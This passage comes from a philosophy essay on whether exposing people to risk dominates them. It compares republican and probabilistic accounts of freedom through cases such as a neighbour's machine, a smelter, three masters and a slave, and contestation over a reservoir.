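People can also object to being ranked below others without objecting to anyone's power over them. In Maheshwari and Nyholm's version of the cleaners' case, the company carefully informs and protects its office staff but keeps the cleaners uninformed. Suppose a committee fully answerable to the cleaners had made this decision because its members thought office workers mattered more. The cleaners could remove the committee, so its power over them would not be unchecked, but they could still object that it had treated their safety as less important. Owens takes an example of rank without command from the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, who described American tribes whose chiefs had many more wives and much more prestige than anyone else, but little or no authority to give orders.

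Pettit therefore seems right that there are two complaints, and the cleaners could make both. Claimed authority applies more widely than either complaint, but this is partly because it is easy to describe a wrong as deciding something that was up to someone else. In the table, the account of claimed authority combines Kumar's and Oberdiek's arguments, and the account of independence follows Ripstein.

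| Case | Domination | Independence | Claimed authority | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping victim | Disputed. Pettit allows that brief power can dominate; Gädeke would say no wherever the law punishes such games. | The risk alone is no wrong. Touching the sleeper with the gun would be. | Wrong. The friend takes a decision that belonged to the sleeper. | No complaint. The game is brief and secret, and the two are otherwise equals. |
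| Drunk driver | Disputed. Maheshwari and Nyholm say he dominates; Gädeke would disagree where the police enforce the law. | No wrong to the pedestrian unless he injures her, though the state may still punish him. | Wrong. He exceeds the risk that she may expect drivers to impose. | No complaint. They are strangers and the danger lasts seconds. |
| Cleaners | Yes, if they cannot afford to refuse and nobody checks the employer. | No wrongful damage without an infection. Possibly wrongful use, if hiding the danger undermined their agreement to do the work. | Wrong, if the employer's real authority over their work did not extend to risking their health without telling them. | Yes, against the people above them but not against the company. Unequal concern for their safety is the clearest ground. |

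## Whether power matters apart from the probability of its use

Republican theorists think a cleaner is badly off under an employer's unchecked power even if the employer never uses it. A simpler explanation is that such power is bad because the employer might use it. If that is the whole explanation, domination is just a chance of interference, and saying that imposing a risk on someone dominates them only repeats that it puts them at risk. The power-based account would then add nothing to the usual questions about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

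### Measuring freedom by probability

This objection comes mainly from two defenders of freedom as non-interference, the political philosopher Ian Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer. Republicans had objected that freedom as non-interference leaves out interference that could happen but doesn't. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, reply that it does include such interference, weighted by its probability. On their account, the more likely other people would be to prevent you from doing something if you tried, the less free you are.

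The measure also covers combinations of actions, which lets Carter and Kramer explain much of what is bad about having a master. Suppose a slave could either refuse to bow to her master on Saturday or visit her sister on Sunday, but if she refuses to bow, there is a 90% chance that he will lock her in the next day. She has only a 10% chance of doing both, whereas a free woman could easily do both. The slave is therefore less free even if she always bows and he never locks her in.

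Laborde repeats the objection that probabilistic views would allow a slave to free herself merely by making her master less likely to interfere. Carter and Kramer can reply that if she does this by flattering him, she is safe only while she keeps flattering him, so she still can't do any of the things she wants to do without flattering him.

Carter and Shnayderman think their probabilistic measure of freedom also captures differences that are lost if only the possibility of interference counts. Their example is the USA Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. The political philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini had used the same law to argue that the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree. Carter and Shnayderman compare its effect on two people. Joe is a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South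 Dakota, and Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics. The government could use its new powers against either of them, but is much more likely to use them against Musa. On the probabilistic view, the law therefore reduces Musa's freedom much more than Joe's.

Kramer adds that gaining power is itself a matter of probability. A constitution can make it less likely that anyone will ever be in a position to oppress people, but it can't rule this out. The best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. Someone who cares only about probabilities will therefore support many of the same laws as a republican.

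People can agree about laws without agreeing on why unchecked power is bad. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, gives two reasons why liberals and republicans might reach the same judgments about freedom. Domination and the probability of interference might ultimately be the same thing, or they might be different but usually go together. If they are the same, domination can't explain anything about risk that probability doesn't, but if they are different, it should be possible to separate them and see which one matters.

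### A neighbour with a machine

Anna lives under a cliff, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rockfall will kill her.

Beth lives next door to a man with a dangerous machine. Each year there is a 0.01 chance that he will use it on her, and if he does, it has a 0.1 chance of killing her. Her yearly chance of dying this way is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as Anna's. He knows what the machine can do, and nobody would stop him or punish him for using it.

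Clare lives below a public reservoir under construction, and the blasting also gives her a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year. She and the other villagers elect the council in charge of the work, and she can ask an independent tribunal to halt it.

The three women face the same expected harm, 0.001 deaths a year each. Their probability of suffering interference depends on what counts as interference. Pettit counts knowingly making someone's options more dangerous, so the probability is zero for Anna, 0.01 for Beth and 1 for Clare, because in her case the blasting is already under way. Carter and Kramer count only preventing someone from acting. Death prevents all action, so on their view the probability is 0.001 for Beth, and the same for Clare if accidental deaths count. It is zero for Anna, because no person is responsible for the rocks. Only Beth is dominated, since Anna is in nobody's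 power and Clare shares control over the people who endanger her.

Suppose the neighbour mellows, and the chance that he will use the machine falls from 0.01 to 0.00001. The machine still works, and nobody would stop him from using it. Beth's chance of death falls to 0.00001 × 0.1, or one in a million.

| Case | Yearly chance of death | Chance that someone knowingly endangers her | Chance that other people prevent her from acting | Domination |
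|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (rockfall) | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Beth, at first | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Beth, after her neighbour mellows | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes, as before |
| Clare (reservoir) | 1 in 1,000 | Certain | 1 in 1,000, if accidents count | Little or none |

Beth is now a thousand times safer than Anna or Clare, but she is the only one of them who lives under a neighbour's unchecked power. Most people would still rather live in her house than under the cliff, and I think they would be right. Domination therefore can't be the main thing that matters about a serious risk to life.

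Beth might still have a complaint. Suppose the neighbour on her other side has a gas boiler that an inspector checks every year and that, like the machine, has a one in a million chance of killing her. She seems to have more reason to object to the machine. But the comparison doesn't prove that power makes the difference, because the boiler is useful and the machine would kill her only if someone attacked her.

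### Possible for someone, or possible that someone

Kolodny calls republicans "possibilists" because they think that anyone who can encroach on you dominates you, however inclined that person is to hold back. As Pettit quotes him, Kolodny takes their worry to be only that "there is some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well". Kolodny thinks people should care about what actually happens, including who ranks below whom. Unlike Carter and Kramer, he doesn't want to replace possibility with probability.

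Pettit replies that Kolodny has confused two kinds of possibility. It is possible *for* Beth's neighbour to turn the machine on her tonight, since he has everything he needs except the wish to do it. None of Anna's neighbours has such a machine, though it is possible *that* one will get one. Anna has reason to worry about this only to the extent that it is likely. Beth also has a reason to worry that depends on likelihood, and Pettit accepts that she will presumably worry more if her neighbour becomes more likely to act. But she is already in his power, which gives her another reason to worry, however unlikely he is to use it.

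For Pettit, domination is a fact about the actual world. Kolodny comes close to agreeing when he writes that my power over you depends on what I can do to you, not only on what I do.

This is a good answer to the charge of possibilism, but it doesn't answer Carter and Kramer. Something can be a fact about the actual world and still matter only because of what it might lead to. A vase in a padded box is fragile, but its owner need worry about this only if someone might drop it. Pettit has to show that being in someone's power, unlike being fragile, matters apart from what it might lead to. His best argument is that Beth goes about her life only with her neighbour's permission. People can object to needing such permission, as a householder can object to someone else's harmless nap in her bed. But this argument gives no new reason to think that such dependence is bad in itself to anyone who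 doesn't already think so.

Pettit's distinction is also less sharp than it looks. Suppose the machine needs a battery. If the neighbour has one in his kitchen drawer, he has power over Beth. If he would have to order one from abroad, Pettit would presumably say only that the neighbour might come to have that power. There are many cases in between, such as a battery in a shop an hour away. Pettit can say that domination comes in degrees, depending on how hard it would be for the neighbour to act. But the harder it is, the less likely he is to act, so Kramer will say that this is another way of talking about probability.

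An existing person's ability to interfere is also not enough for domination. Carter and Shnayderman describe a man called Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep, and presumably knows it. Republicans don't want to say that she is like a slave-owner, and the obvious difference is that she would go to prison for stabbing him. But the threat of prison only makes her less likely to stab Mark, not unable to.

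### Which probability?

Both sides therefore care about probability, but about different probabilities. Let *w* be the probability that Beth's neighbour comes to want to use the machine on her, supposing that doing so had no drawbacks for him. Let *s* be the probability that he uses it if he wants to, given any locks, inspectors and penalties in place. If he never uses it without wanting to, the probability that he exposes her to the machine is *w* × *s*.

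When Beth's neighbour mellowed, *w* fell from 0.01 to 0.00001 and *s* stayed at 1. Suppose the village had instead fitted a lock that would stop him 999 times out of 1,000. Then *w* would still be 0.01 but *s* would be 0.001, so *w* × *s* would again be 0.00001. Beth is equally safe either way. If these figures hold whatever she does, Carter and Kramer have no reason to prefer the lock, but republicans do, because *s* measures how far her safety depends on what her neighbour wants.

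This fits Lovett and Pettit's view of probability in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019). They deny being hostile to it, and they want social structures to make non-domination as probable as possible. They also want protections that make non-interference as probable as possible where one person has the power to interfere with another. Roughly, they want *s* to be low whatever *w* is.

There are also ordinary safety reasons to prefer the lock. Nobody could know that *w* was exactly 0.00001, and it might rise if the neighbour started drinking or if Beth complained about his hedge. He might sell the house, with the machine in it, to somebody worse. A lock is also much easier to check than a man's character. Carter and Kramer can accept all of these as reasons to think that the danger is greater than it looks, or that Beth has to be careful around him. Republicans need a reason that would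 still hold if she knew that none of these things would happen.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they deny that powerful people can reduce domination at all by regulating themselves. Pettit requires an external check, or else something inside the person that disables him, as a deep-seated neurosis might. So the neighbour dominates Beth as much as before if he grows kinder, but no longer dominates her if he develops such a phobia of the machine that he can't touch it. It is hard to see why Beth should care so much about this difference if she is equally safe either way. Pettit might reply that the neighbour could decide to stop being kind but couldn't decide to stop being phobic, though people don't usually decide to stop being kind either.

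### Laborde's middle view

Laborde also separates these probabilities, but she is more interested in what the people around the neighbour would do. She defines domination as subjection to a "robustly empowered will". Someone's will is robustly empowered if laws, customs and other people's cooperation reliably let him do as he likes to you, and this is public knowledge. She thinks it can matter how likely others are to let him get away with hurting you, but not how likely he is to want to.

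If everyone in Beth's village accepts that her neighbour may use the machine as he pleases, he fully dominates her, however much he mellows. If the police and the other villagers would reliably act against him, he doesn't dominate her, even if there is some chance that he will use the machine in secret and escape. For Laborde, probability matters only between these extremes, in cases of contingent domination. Suppose the law forbids him to use the machine, but one night in four the officer on duty is his cousin, who would cover for him, so nothing would hold him back. Laborde would say that Beth is unfree in proportion to that one in four chance. The village could end this by transferring the cousin, even if the neighbour's character stayed the same.

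Laborde's view also helps with an example from the political scientist Ian Shapiro, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he beats up only black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. Pettit can say that the bully has power over all of them but that the black children are in more danger. Laborde's view suggests asking what the teachers would do. If they would punish him for hitting a white child but not for hitting a black one, he dominates only the black children, whomever he wants to hit. If they would ignore both, he dominates the white children too, and saying so no longer seems as odd.

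A critic could ask why Laborde treats the cousin's willingness to help as a matter of probability but not the neighbour's willingness to act, since both depend on what somebody happens to want. Laborde could answer that Beth's complaint is about depending on her neighbour's will, so his being friendly doesn't weaken it, whereas the cousin matters because he helps to give the neighbour his power. This answer is consistent, but it assumes that depending on someone's will is bad in itself, which Carter and Kramer deny. Laborde therefore gives a better account of when people have power over others, but she doesn't show that this power matters apart from its use.

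Laborde then asks whose estimate of the probability should count. This raises what statisticians call the reference class problem. A young black man might compare himself with all citizens, with young black men, or with those who live in his neighbourhood and dress as he does, and each comparison gives him a different chance of suffering police violence. Laborde follows Oberdiek in holding that the relevant risk is the one a person's evidence justifies them in believing they face. She thinks the people who live with a danger often have the best evidence about it. One example is "the talk", in which black American parents teach their children how to move, speak and dress so as not to alarm armed police.

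She thinks people have good reason for fear only if their evidence is something they could share with others and is not false. Some women, for example, may believe that strangers are more dangerous to them than the men they live with, when the available evidence suggests the opposite. Her test is more helpful than either of Pettit's accounts of when a reason for fear is good, because it defers neither to local standards nor simply to whoever is afraid.

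The reference class problem affects Carter and Kramer as well, because they need a probability of interference to say how free somebody is. There are records of rockfalls, so someone could estimate Anna's risk fairly well. Nobody keeps records of neighbours with machines like the one Beth's neighbour has, so any figure for the probability that he will interfere would be a guess about one man's character.

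### What each side has to accept

Republicans have to accept that Beth has a complaint about a man who will almost certainly never hurt her, and that this complaint is as strong as it was when he was a thousand times more likely to do so. This is easier to believe if the complaint is only one of several. On Pettit's view, Beth's concern about the probability of being killed has almost disappeared, but her concern about being in her neighbour's power remains.

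But a complaint is less about risk the less it depends on probability. The neighbour would wrong Beth much more seriously by turning on the machine if it had a one in ten chance of killing her than if it had a one in a million chance. His power to decide whether she runs the risk is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore need probability and severity to explain how bad it is to impose a particular risk, and can use power only to explain the further complaint that the wrong person controlled it.

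Carter and Kramer have to accept that a slave has no special complaint about her lack of freedom if her master is reliably kind. According to Carter and Shnayderman, the master would have to be extremely unlikely ever to interfere with her, whatever she did, and extremely unlikely to sell her, give her away, or die without arranging for her to be freed. They call such a case "mind-bogglingly unrealistic", but accept that in it she could be virtually as free as someone who was not a slave.

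Most people will find this harder to accept than the republicans' verdict on Beth. But the slave can object to more than her master's ability to interfere. The law treats her as his property and gives him the right to order her about, and other people probably look down on her. Carter and Kramer can condemn all of that without calling it a loss of freedom, and Kolodny can condemn much of it as inferiority. Beth's neighbour has no right to give her orders and does not rank above her, so Beth's case is a better test of whether power matters by itself. If she were certain that he would never use the machine, she might still want him to get rid of it, but she would have much less to complain about than the slave.

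## Everyday risks and the objection that everyone dominates everyone

Almost anyone can endanger other people, even without a machine as unusual as the one Beth's neighbour has. A driver could swerve onto the pavement, and a few strangers acting together could overpower nearly anybody. If people dominate you whenever they could hurt you, however unlikely they are to do it, then republicans seem forced to conclude that domination is everywhere. A weaker version of this objection concerns ordinary risky activities, and a stronger one concerns groups.

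### Driving and frisbee

People who throw a frisbee in a park expose everyone nearby to a slight risk of injury without asking permission. Drivers expose pedestrians and one another to a greater risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that, on their account, both activities may involve some domination. That seems to put a frisbee game in the same category as sending Carrion to clean a floor without a warning. They answer that everyday domination is only a pro tanto wrong, which the benefits often outweigh.

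But benefits can't easily explain the difference. A game of frisbee gives a few people a pleasant afternoon, whereas driverless cars might one day prevent many fatal crashes. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that Mr O'Polka might eventually benefit from the tests in his neighbourhood, but they don't think this outweighs his complaint. If fun can outweigh the domination in the park but safer roads can't outweigh the domination in Chandler, there must be much less domination in the park.

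That seems right. Someone sitting near the players can move to another bench or shout at them, and since they could hardly do worse than bruise her, she has no reason to flatter them. Drivers can do far worse, but they need a licence, must keep to speed limits, and may go to prison if they run people over. Pedestrians also help to elect the governments that make these rules. Drivers therefore have little power to endanger people at will and with impunity. Maheshwari and Nyholm objected partly that Arizona excused companies from such checks, for instance by not requiring certain special safety licences. They would do better to say that ordinary drivers hardly dominate anyone where the law works than to say that the benefits make up for the domination.

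Lazar (2021), in *Micro-domination*, doubts that anyone should worry if a little domination remains. In an example he takes from Christopher McCammon, a man owns the only swimming pool for a hundred miles and his neighbour tries to keep his favour. McCammon thinks a definition of domination should exclude such "cheap" cases. Lazar would rather include them and admit that some domination is trivial. He notes that republicans have a poor record of judging which ordinary relationships are harmless. Some used to complain that rulers treated men like women, without seeing anything wrong with how men treated women. So if a theory implies that there is domination in ordinary life, that isn't a decisive objection to it, as long as it can still distinguish serious cases from trivial ones.

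### When everyone is armed

Drivers might also defend themselves by saying that they expose one another to about the same risk. Andreas Schmidt's work on guns casts doubt on this defence. He thinks the equally armed residents of his Wild West town dominate one another, which gives republicans a reason to support gun control even where nobody has an advantage in weapons.

Giving a second person a gun doesn't take away the first person's power. If only one of 100 townspeople has a gun, he has power over 99 people. If all of them have guns, each has power over 99 others, so there are 9,900 such relationships. The inequality is gone, but everyone now depends on everyone else's restraint. Fear of retaliation doesn't help, because in Schmidt's town whoever shoots first kills, so a frightened person has a reason to shoot first.

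If Schmidt is right, imposing the same risk on others doesn't defeat a person's complaint about domination. MacRae, who denies that equals can dominate each other, would describe the town differently, but the people in it would be in just as much danger. Much of the risk on the roads isn't mutual anyway. A driver can kill a child playing in a cul-de-sac, while the child poses almost no danger to the driver.

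### Hansson's rule

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks when other people may override it. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, he holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure belongs to a social system of risk-taking that benefits that person. This explains why driving is usually acceptable without anyone having to weigh up every trip. Even someone who has never driven benefits from ambulances and from lorries that bring food to the shops, but she gains nothing more if the system also lets people drive drunk.

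However, Hansson's rule, as they report it, sets no condition on who controls the system. Suppose a master sends his slaves down a dangerous mine, but spends so much of the profit on their food and medicine that they live longer than they would have otherwise. The system works to their advantage, but they have no say in it. Maheshwari and Nyholm add the condition that the system, or the personal interaction, must not involve domination. This rules out the mine, and could also rule out the tests in Chandler, even if the residents ended up safer.

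The added condition conflicts with Maheshwari and Nyholm's defence of driving, because it makes any exposure to risk that involves domination unacceptable, whatever the benefits. They could say that driving under good laws involves no domination, but every law leaves drivers some discretion. It would be more plausible to forbid only serious domination, but they would then need a way to tell how much is too much.

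### Three masters and a slave

The stronger objection is that nobody can ever be free in the republican sense, because people who could join forces against you already dominate you. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines three masters, none of whom can control a slave alone, though any two could together. One master wants to attack the slave, and the other two refuse to help. The slave is in the power of those two, since the attack would go ahead if either changed her mind.

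Suppose all three masters are benevolent. Two of them, rather than one, would have to turn against the slave, but he would still do well to stay on good terms with them, because only their goodwill protects him. Republicans say goodwill is not enough when there is a single kindly master. Simpson argues that it can't be enough here either, so the three masters dominate the slave together even though none dominates him alone.

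Simpson's more realistic example is a Dalit, a member of the castes that others once called untouchable, who takes water from a well that higher castes also use. The man is young, strong and armed with a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. The villagers in the example have come to reject the caste system, and the man no longer thinks about the danger. But if only their convictions hold them back, Pettit's account implies that he is still in their power. Simpson thinks the same is true of everyone who lives among other people, including kings and presidents. The police can't solve the problem, because police officers could join forces too.

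Republicans can't simply deny that unorganized people have power, because they rely on that power themselves. They think the state will dominate its citizens unless the citizens are ready to resist it, in the last resort by revolution. No citizen can carry out a revolution alone, and citizens as a whole are not an organization with a will of its own. If citizens have power over the government because they could act together, a crowd has power over an individual for the same reason, and if citizens lack that power, the state dominates everyone.

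Kolodny also objects that republicans make domination inescapable, because any other person's uncontrolled power would count. He calls this "Will Universal", as Icardi (2025) explains in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*. But Kolodny also proposed a test on the republicans' behalf that might seem to answer Simpson's objection. Under this test, a person has the power to attack you only if the attack would happen when that person wanted it and everyone else's intentions stayed the same. None of the three benevolent masters passes, because none would find a helper. Simpson replies that no citizen would pass a similar test for power over the state. Nor would anyone on a beach have the power to rescue a swimmer whom only a human chain could reach, although the people there could clearly rescue him together.

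Maheshwari and Nyholm's reply about driving, that the benefits outweigh the domination, doesn't help here because the villagers are not doing anything to the Dalit that could have benefits. Simpson also denies that this kind of domination is mild, since a mob can form quickly and kill someone, and republicans say it doesn't matter how unlikely that is. If everyone suffers severe domination from the people around them, domination can't explain what was special about Carrion's complaint.

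### When a crowd has power

One reply is that an unformed group is not yet an agent, so it can't dominate anyone. *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit's answer to Simpson, defines freedom in relation to individuals and "suitably organized groups". Pettit had long held that a group that might organize itself is only a potential dominator. In the terms he uses against Kolodny, it is possible that the villagers will attack the Dalit, but not yet possible for them to do so.

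This seems right about people who would need months to organize, but it is less convincing about the three masters, who might need only a nod to coordinate. The state also remains a problem. Lovett and Pettit think that citizens who campaign and vote are already acting as a team. But they allow, at least for the sake of argument, that the citizens who would resist a lawless government are only a potential team, because working democracies rarely need such resistance. So they have to explain why these citizens have power together and the villagers don't.

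*Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) offers an explanation from game theory. Suppose two strangers in a restaurant could keep a customer out, but only if both stood in the doorway. Each gains 5 if she is kept out and loses 1 by getting up. If both get up, each ends up with 5 − 1 = 4. If only one does, he loses 1 and she walks in anyway. If neither does, both get 0. Each will therefore get up if he expects the other to, and stay in his seat if he doesn't. If each expects the other to stay seated, neither will get up, however much they dislike her, because anyone who got up alone would still lose 1, even if keeping her out were worth 500 to him.

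On this view, a group has the ability to stop you only if its members would do so if each of them wanted to and cared enough. Strangers usually lack this ability because they can't count on one another. Citizens can have it if elections, protests and a tradition of public spirit lead them to expect that others will join in. Most subjects of the old European monarchies lacked it, which is why successful revolutions were rare.

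Whether the Dalit at the well is dominated depends on what the villagers believe about one another. If they all reject caste and know that the others do too, a villager who secretly changed his mind would expect no help in enforcing it, so as a group they have no power over the man. If instead people in the area generally support caste rules and would help enforce them, he is dominated even if the few villagers at the well are exceptions who mean him no harm, and both verdicts seem right.

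Ingham and Lovett also explain why ordinary people with the ability to hurt you needn't dominate you. A man could lock his flatmate in her room if he were willing to go to prison for it. They think this possibility is "ignorable", because nobody would act differently if everyone knew, and knew that everyone else knew, that he would never do it. By contrast, a wife under traditional family law may be certain that her husband would never stop her from working, but employers who are less sure might not offer her a job. The same test answers the worry about driving, because pedestrians already behave as if no driver would accept a prison sentence to run them over.

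This is the most convincing of the replies, though it makes freedom depend heavily on what people expect of one another. One of the strangers in the restaurant could suggest blocking the door, and if the other agreed, they would have the power they had lacked. Ingham and Lovett answer that in a healthy society, anyone who tried this could expect disapproval. But then the customer relies partly on other people's decency, which is close to Simpson's own conclusion that nobody can be free without the civic virtue of others.

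Their test also has trouble with secret risks. Before the game of Russian roulette, nobody suspects your friend of wanting to play it, so nobody would act differently on learning that he never would. By this test he doesn't dominate you, even though he is about to load the revolver. Nor would a master whom everybody trusted completely dominate anyone, though he is the purest version of republicans' favourite example of domination. The test does count the cleaners as dominated, because in March 2020 they had good reason to wonder where their employers might send them, and a guarantee that everyone believed would have changed how they behaved.

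Icardi answers Kolodny by adopting Gädeke's view that a mugger dominates his victim only where society would let him get away with it. On this view, domination depends on a lasting inequality of power that social structures support. Frisbee players and strangers in a restaurant have no such advantage, so they don't dominate anyone. But higher castes dominate Dalits as long as caste norms survive, whatever the people at the well want.

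This makes domination much less common, perhaps too uncommon. Schmidt's townspeople would no longer dominate one another, but some great powers don't come from social structures. Icardi mentions Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could easily interfere with a whole community, but has gone to live on a nearby hill. His power is neither a passing opportunity, like a mugger's, nor the product of a social norm, so it is unclear how Gädeke's account would classify him. Much the same is true of someone who built a machine that nobody else could stop.

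### Ten thousand stoves

People can kill you without dominating you. Suppose that 10,000 households in your town burn wood, and the smoke from each gives you an independent 1 in 10 million chance of dying each year. Your total annual risk is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.09995%. In the next town, nobody burns wood, but a smelter gives each resident a 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) chance of dying each year. The two risks differ by only about 1 in 2 million.

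| | 10,000 households | One smelter |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death | 0.09995% | 0.1% |
| Yearly risk if one household, or the smelter, becomes ten times as dangerous | 0.10004% | 1% |
| Who could halve the risk | About 5,000 households, by giving up their stoves | The smelter's owner |

Someone who cares only about the size of the risk has almost no reason to prefer either town, but the smelter's owner has far more power over the residents than any single household does. If nobody checks the owner, the residents have good reason to avoid displeasing him, whereas trying to win the favor of 10,000 households one by one would be pointless. The households resemble what Lovett and Pettit call a multitude, such as consumers whose purchases together move a price that no single consumer controls.

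Concentrated power isn't worse in every way, since the owner could make everyone much safer tomorrow and no single household could. People who live among the stoves may have a strong complaint against a council that refuses to regulate the stoves, but their complaint isn't that any household dominates them.

The comparison works partly because a stove can't do much more harm than it already does. A driver might also expose you to a risk of only 1 in 10 million in a year of normal driving, but he could kill you any day he chose. The size of the risk someone imposes is therefore a poor guide to how much power they have.

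Lazar's idea of micro-domination might seem to show that small powers add up. He takes the term from Tom O'Shea, who described a psychiatric patient whose nurses could decide when he used the phone and whom he spent time with. No single decision mattered much, but together they were stifling. O'Shea warned that "countless smaller tributaries" of power could threaten people as much as a few large ones. Lazar adds the case of a factory manager who can give a worker the most repetitive tasks every week. One week of this will do her no lasting injury but a career of it will, so anyone who examined the manager's decisions one at a time would miss the danger.

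This is a good reason not to judge the smelter day by day. Its yearly risk works out to about 1 in 365,000 per day. If the law ignored any decision that carried a risk below 1 in 100,000, the owner could decide every morning to run the furnace without ever breaking the law. Few residents would think a single day's smoke worth a lawsuit. But one man makes all these decisions, so it makes sense to add them up and ask how much power he has over the people nearby.

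Lazar's examples all concern a single relationship or institution, but nothing similar connects 10,000 people who light their stoves to keep warm. Their smoke adds up, but it doesn't put you in anyone's power.

Shared expectations could change that without any organization. Suppose each household would burn dirtier fuel whenever a family of the wrong caste moved in, and everyone knew the others would do the same. No single household could do the family much harm, and the neighbours might never discuss it. But the family would have to worry about what the town thought of them, much as the people near the smelter have to worry about its owner.

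## What would make exposure to risk accountable

People who live near the smelter might not want it to close, since it may employ half the town. If they object to the owner's power over them, it should be possible to answer their complaint without removing all of the danger. Clare, who lives below the reservoir, also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, but she is in hardly anyone's power because she shares control over the people who endanger her.

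### Asking everyone

The owner could ask the residents for permission, as doctors ask their patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this gives one layperson a veto, even against many expert physicians. A patient who refuses an operation doesn't stop anyone else from having one.

Smoke, by contrast, reaches everyone in town or no one. Suppose there are 10,000 residents and each is 99.9% likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

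Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is starting to lift. The driver asks a passenger and his family whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Letting the family refuse works well in a taxi, but Häggström is writing about companies whose products might endanger everyone on Earth. For that case he accepts a dilemma from Hansson: giving everyone a veto would stop every project that affects many people, but without a veto some people have no way to opt out, so it is misleading to speak of informed consent.

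People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance that AI wipes out humanity, in return for its benefits. Aaronson calls this number his "Faust parameter" and regards it as a matter of individual judgment. If everyone had a veto, the most cautious person would set the limit for everyone. If anyone able to create the risk could go ahead, the boldest of them would set it. A majority vote would put it near the middle of the range.

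A veto meant to protect people from their neighbours can also give each of them unchecked power over the others' safety. Suppose the town needs a flood barrier, and building it involves a small risk to everyone nearby. A single resident could block it and leave the others exposed to floods for as long as he liked, or make them pay for his agreement.

Consent is not always enough, either. Carrion might have signed a form accepting the risk of infection because she couldn't afford to lose her job, and her employer would have had as much power over her as before. Hansson adds that consent comes too late, because it lets people accept or refuse a finished proposal when they might have wanted a say in drawing up the alternatives.

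Häggström calls for companies to get collective democratic consent before they go ahead. That would require elections in which the risk was the central campaign issue and voters understood it. Some voters would still be outvoted, so this is closer to what republican theorists call control than to medical consent.

### Sharing control

Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people exposed to a risk a role in deciding about it, so that they can make their own proposals and hold others to account. They borrow Pettit's term "anti-power" for the resources and protections that let people resist domination. They do not specify the procedure, but Pettit's work on the state provides some detail.

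In his 2012 book, Pettit argues that a state does not dominate its citizens if they control it in the right way. Guillery's *Domination and enforcement* sets out his conditions for this control, which must be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious. Control is individualized if each citizen has an equal share in it, so it isn't enough for "the people" to have control as a body. It is unconditioned if it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the government or anyone else. It is efficacious if it determines what the government does.

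People can have equal control over a decision without all getting their way. Pettit proposes the tough-luck test. Suppose the state decides to build a prison near your home. The system passes if you have good reason to think that this was bad luck and not the result of officials' hostility or indifference to you. It can pass even if an official disliked you, as long as the system, working properly, would have chosen the same site anyway. Clare could apply the test to the reservoir. She was unlucky if engineers chose her valley for its rock, but she has a complaint about power if they chose it because the minister's brother lives in the next valley.

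Voting alone won't pass this test. Suppose 300 people live below the reservoir and 30,000 live in the town that will drink the water. Each person has one vote, and the villagers lose every time. Pettit points out that the villagers would still have equal influence under Kolodny's formal definition, which requires only that each vote would be equally likely to decide the result if every pattern of votes were equally likely. Kolodny accepts that a permanent minority could satisfy this definition while having very little actual influence.

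Pettit therefore adds contestation, which lets individuals challenge a decision in the courts, in the media or on the streets. For risk, the most important form is being able to take a decision to an impartial body at any time. Unlike a veto, contestation doesn't let one person's refusal stop every project, because Clare can lose her challenge. She can make the council give its reasons, and the tribunal can halt the blasting while it considers her case, but if the reasons are good, the work goes on.

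This right is of little use to people who lack the information or expertise to exercise it. Carrion could not have challenged a danger nobody had told her about. Maheshwari and Nyholm note that decisions about driverless cars are so technical that ordinary residents can hardly assess them, let alone oppose them. Clare may need her own engineer and someone to pay for one.

### Five ways to restrain a smelter

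Republicans object to power that its holder can use at will and with impunity. Maheshwari and Nyholm take impunity to include not having to justify oneself to anyone. The table shows how each of five arrangements would affect the smelter's owner if the town adopted only that one.

| Arrangement | Can he still endanger people at will? | Can he still do so with impunity? |
|---|---|---|
| Published self-restraint | Yes, by withdrawing his promise | Mostly, though he may lose some customers |
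| Disclosure | Yes, in public | Mostly, though people may shame him |
| Compensation | Yes, if he pays | Yes, if he sets the price or can easily afford it |
| Liability after the event | Yes | Not if victims can sue and he can pay |
| Permission in advance from an answerable body | No | No, if it can punish him for acting without permission |

A promise to keep the smoke below some limit can be taken back by whoever made it, like the employer's promise in a staff handbook. Asking for consent doesn't help if asking is also voluntary. Gregory (2023), in *Does the Kantian state dominate?*, raises the case of a slave owner who never does anything to his slaves unless they agree. They are still in his power, because he could stop asking.

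If the owner has to publish measurements of his smoke, he can no longer mislead people about the danger, and misleading them would itself be a form of interference. Some residents might move away, and others might protest. But a warning mainly helps people who can act on it. If Carrion's supervisor had told her about the virus, she would have known the danger, but she might have had to go anyway.

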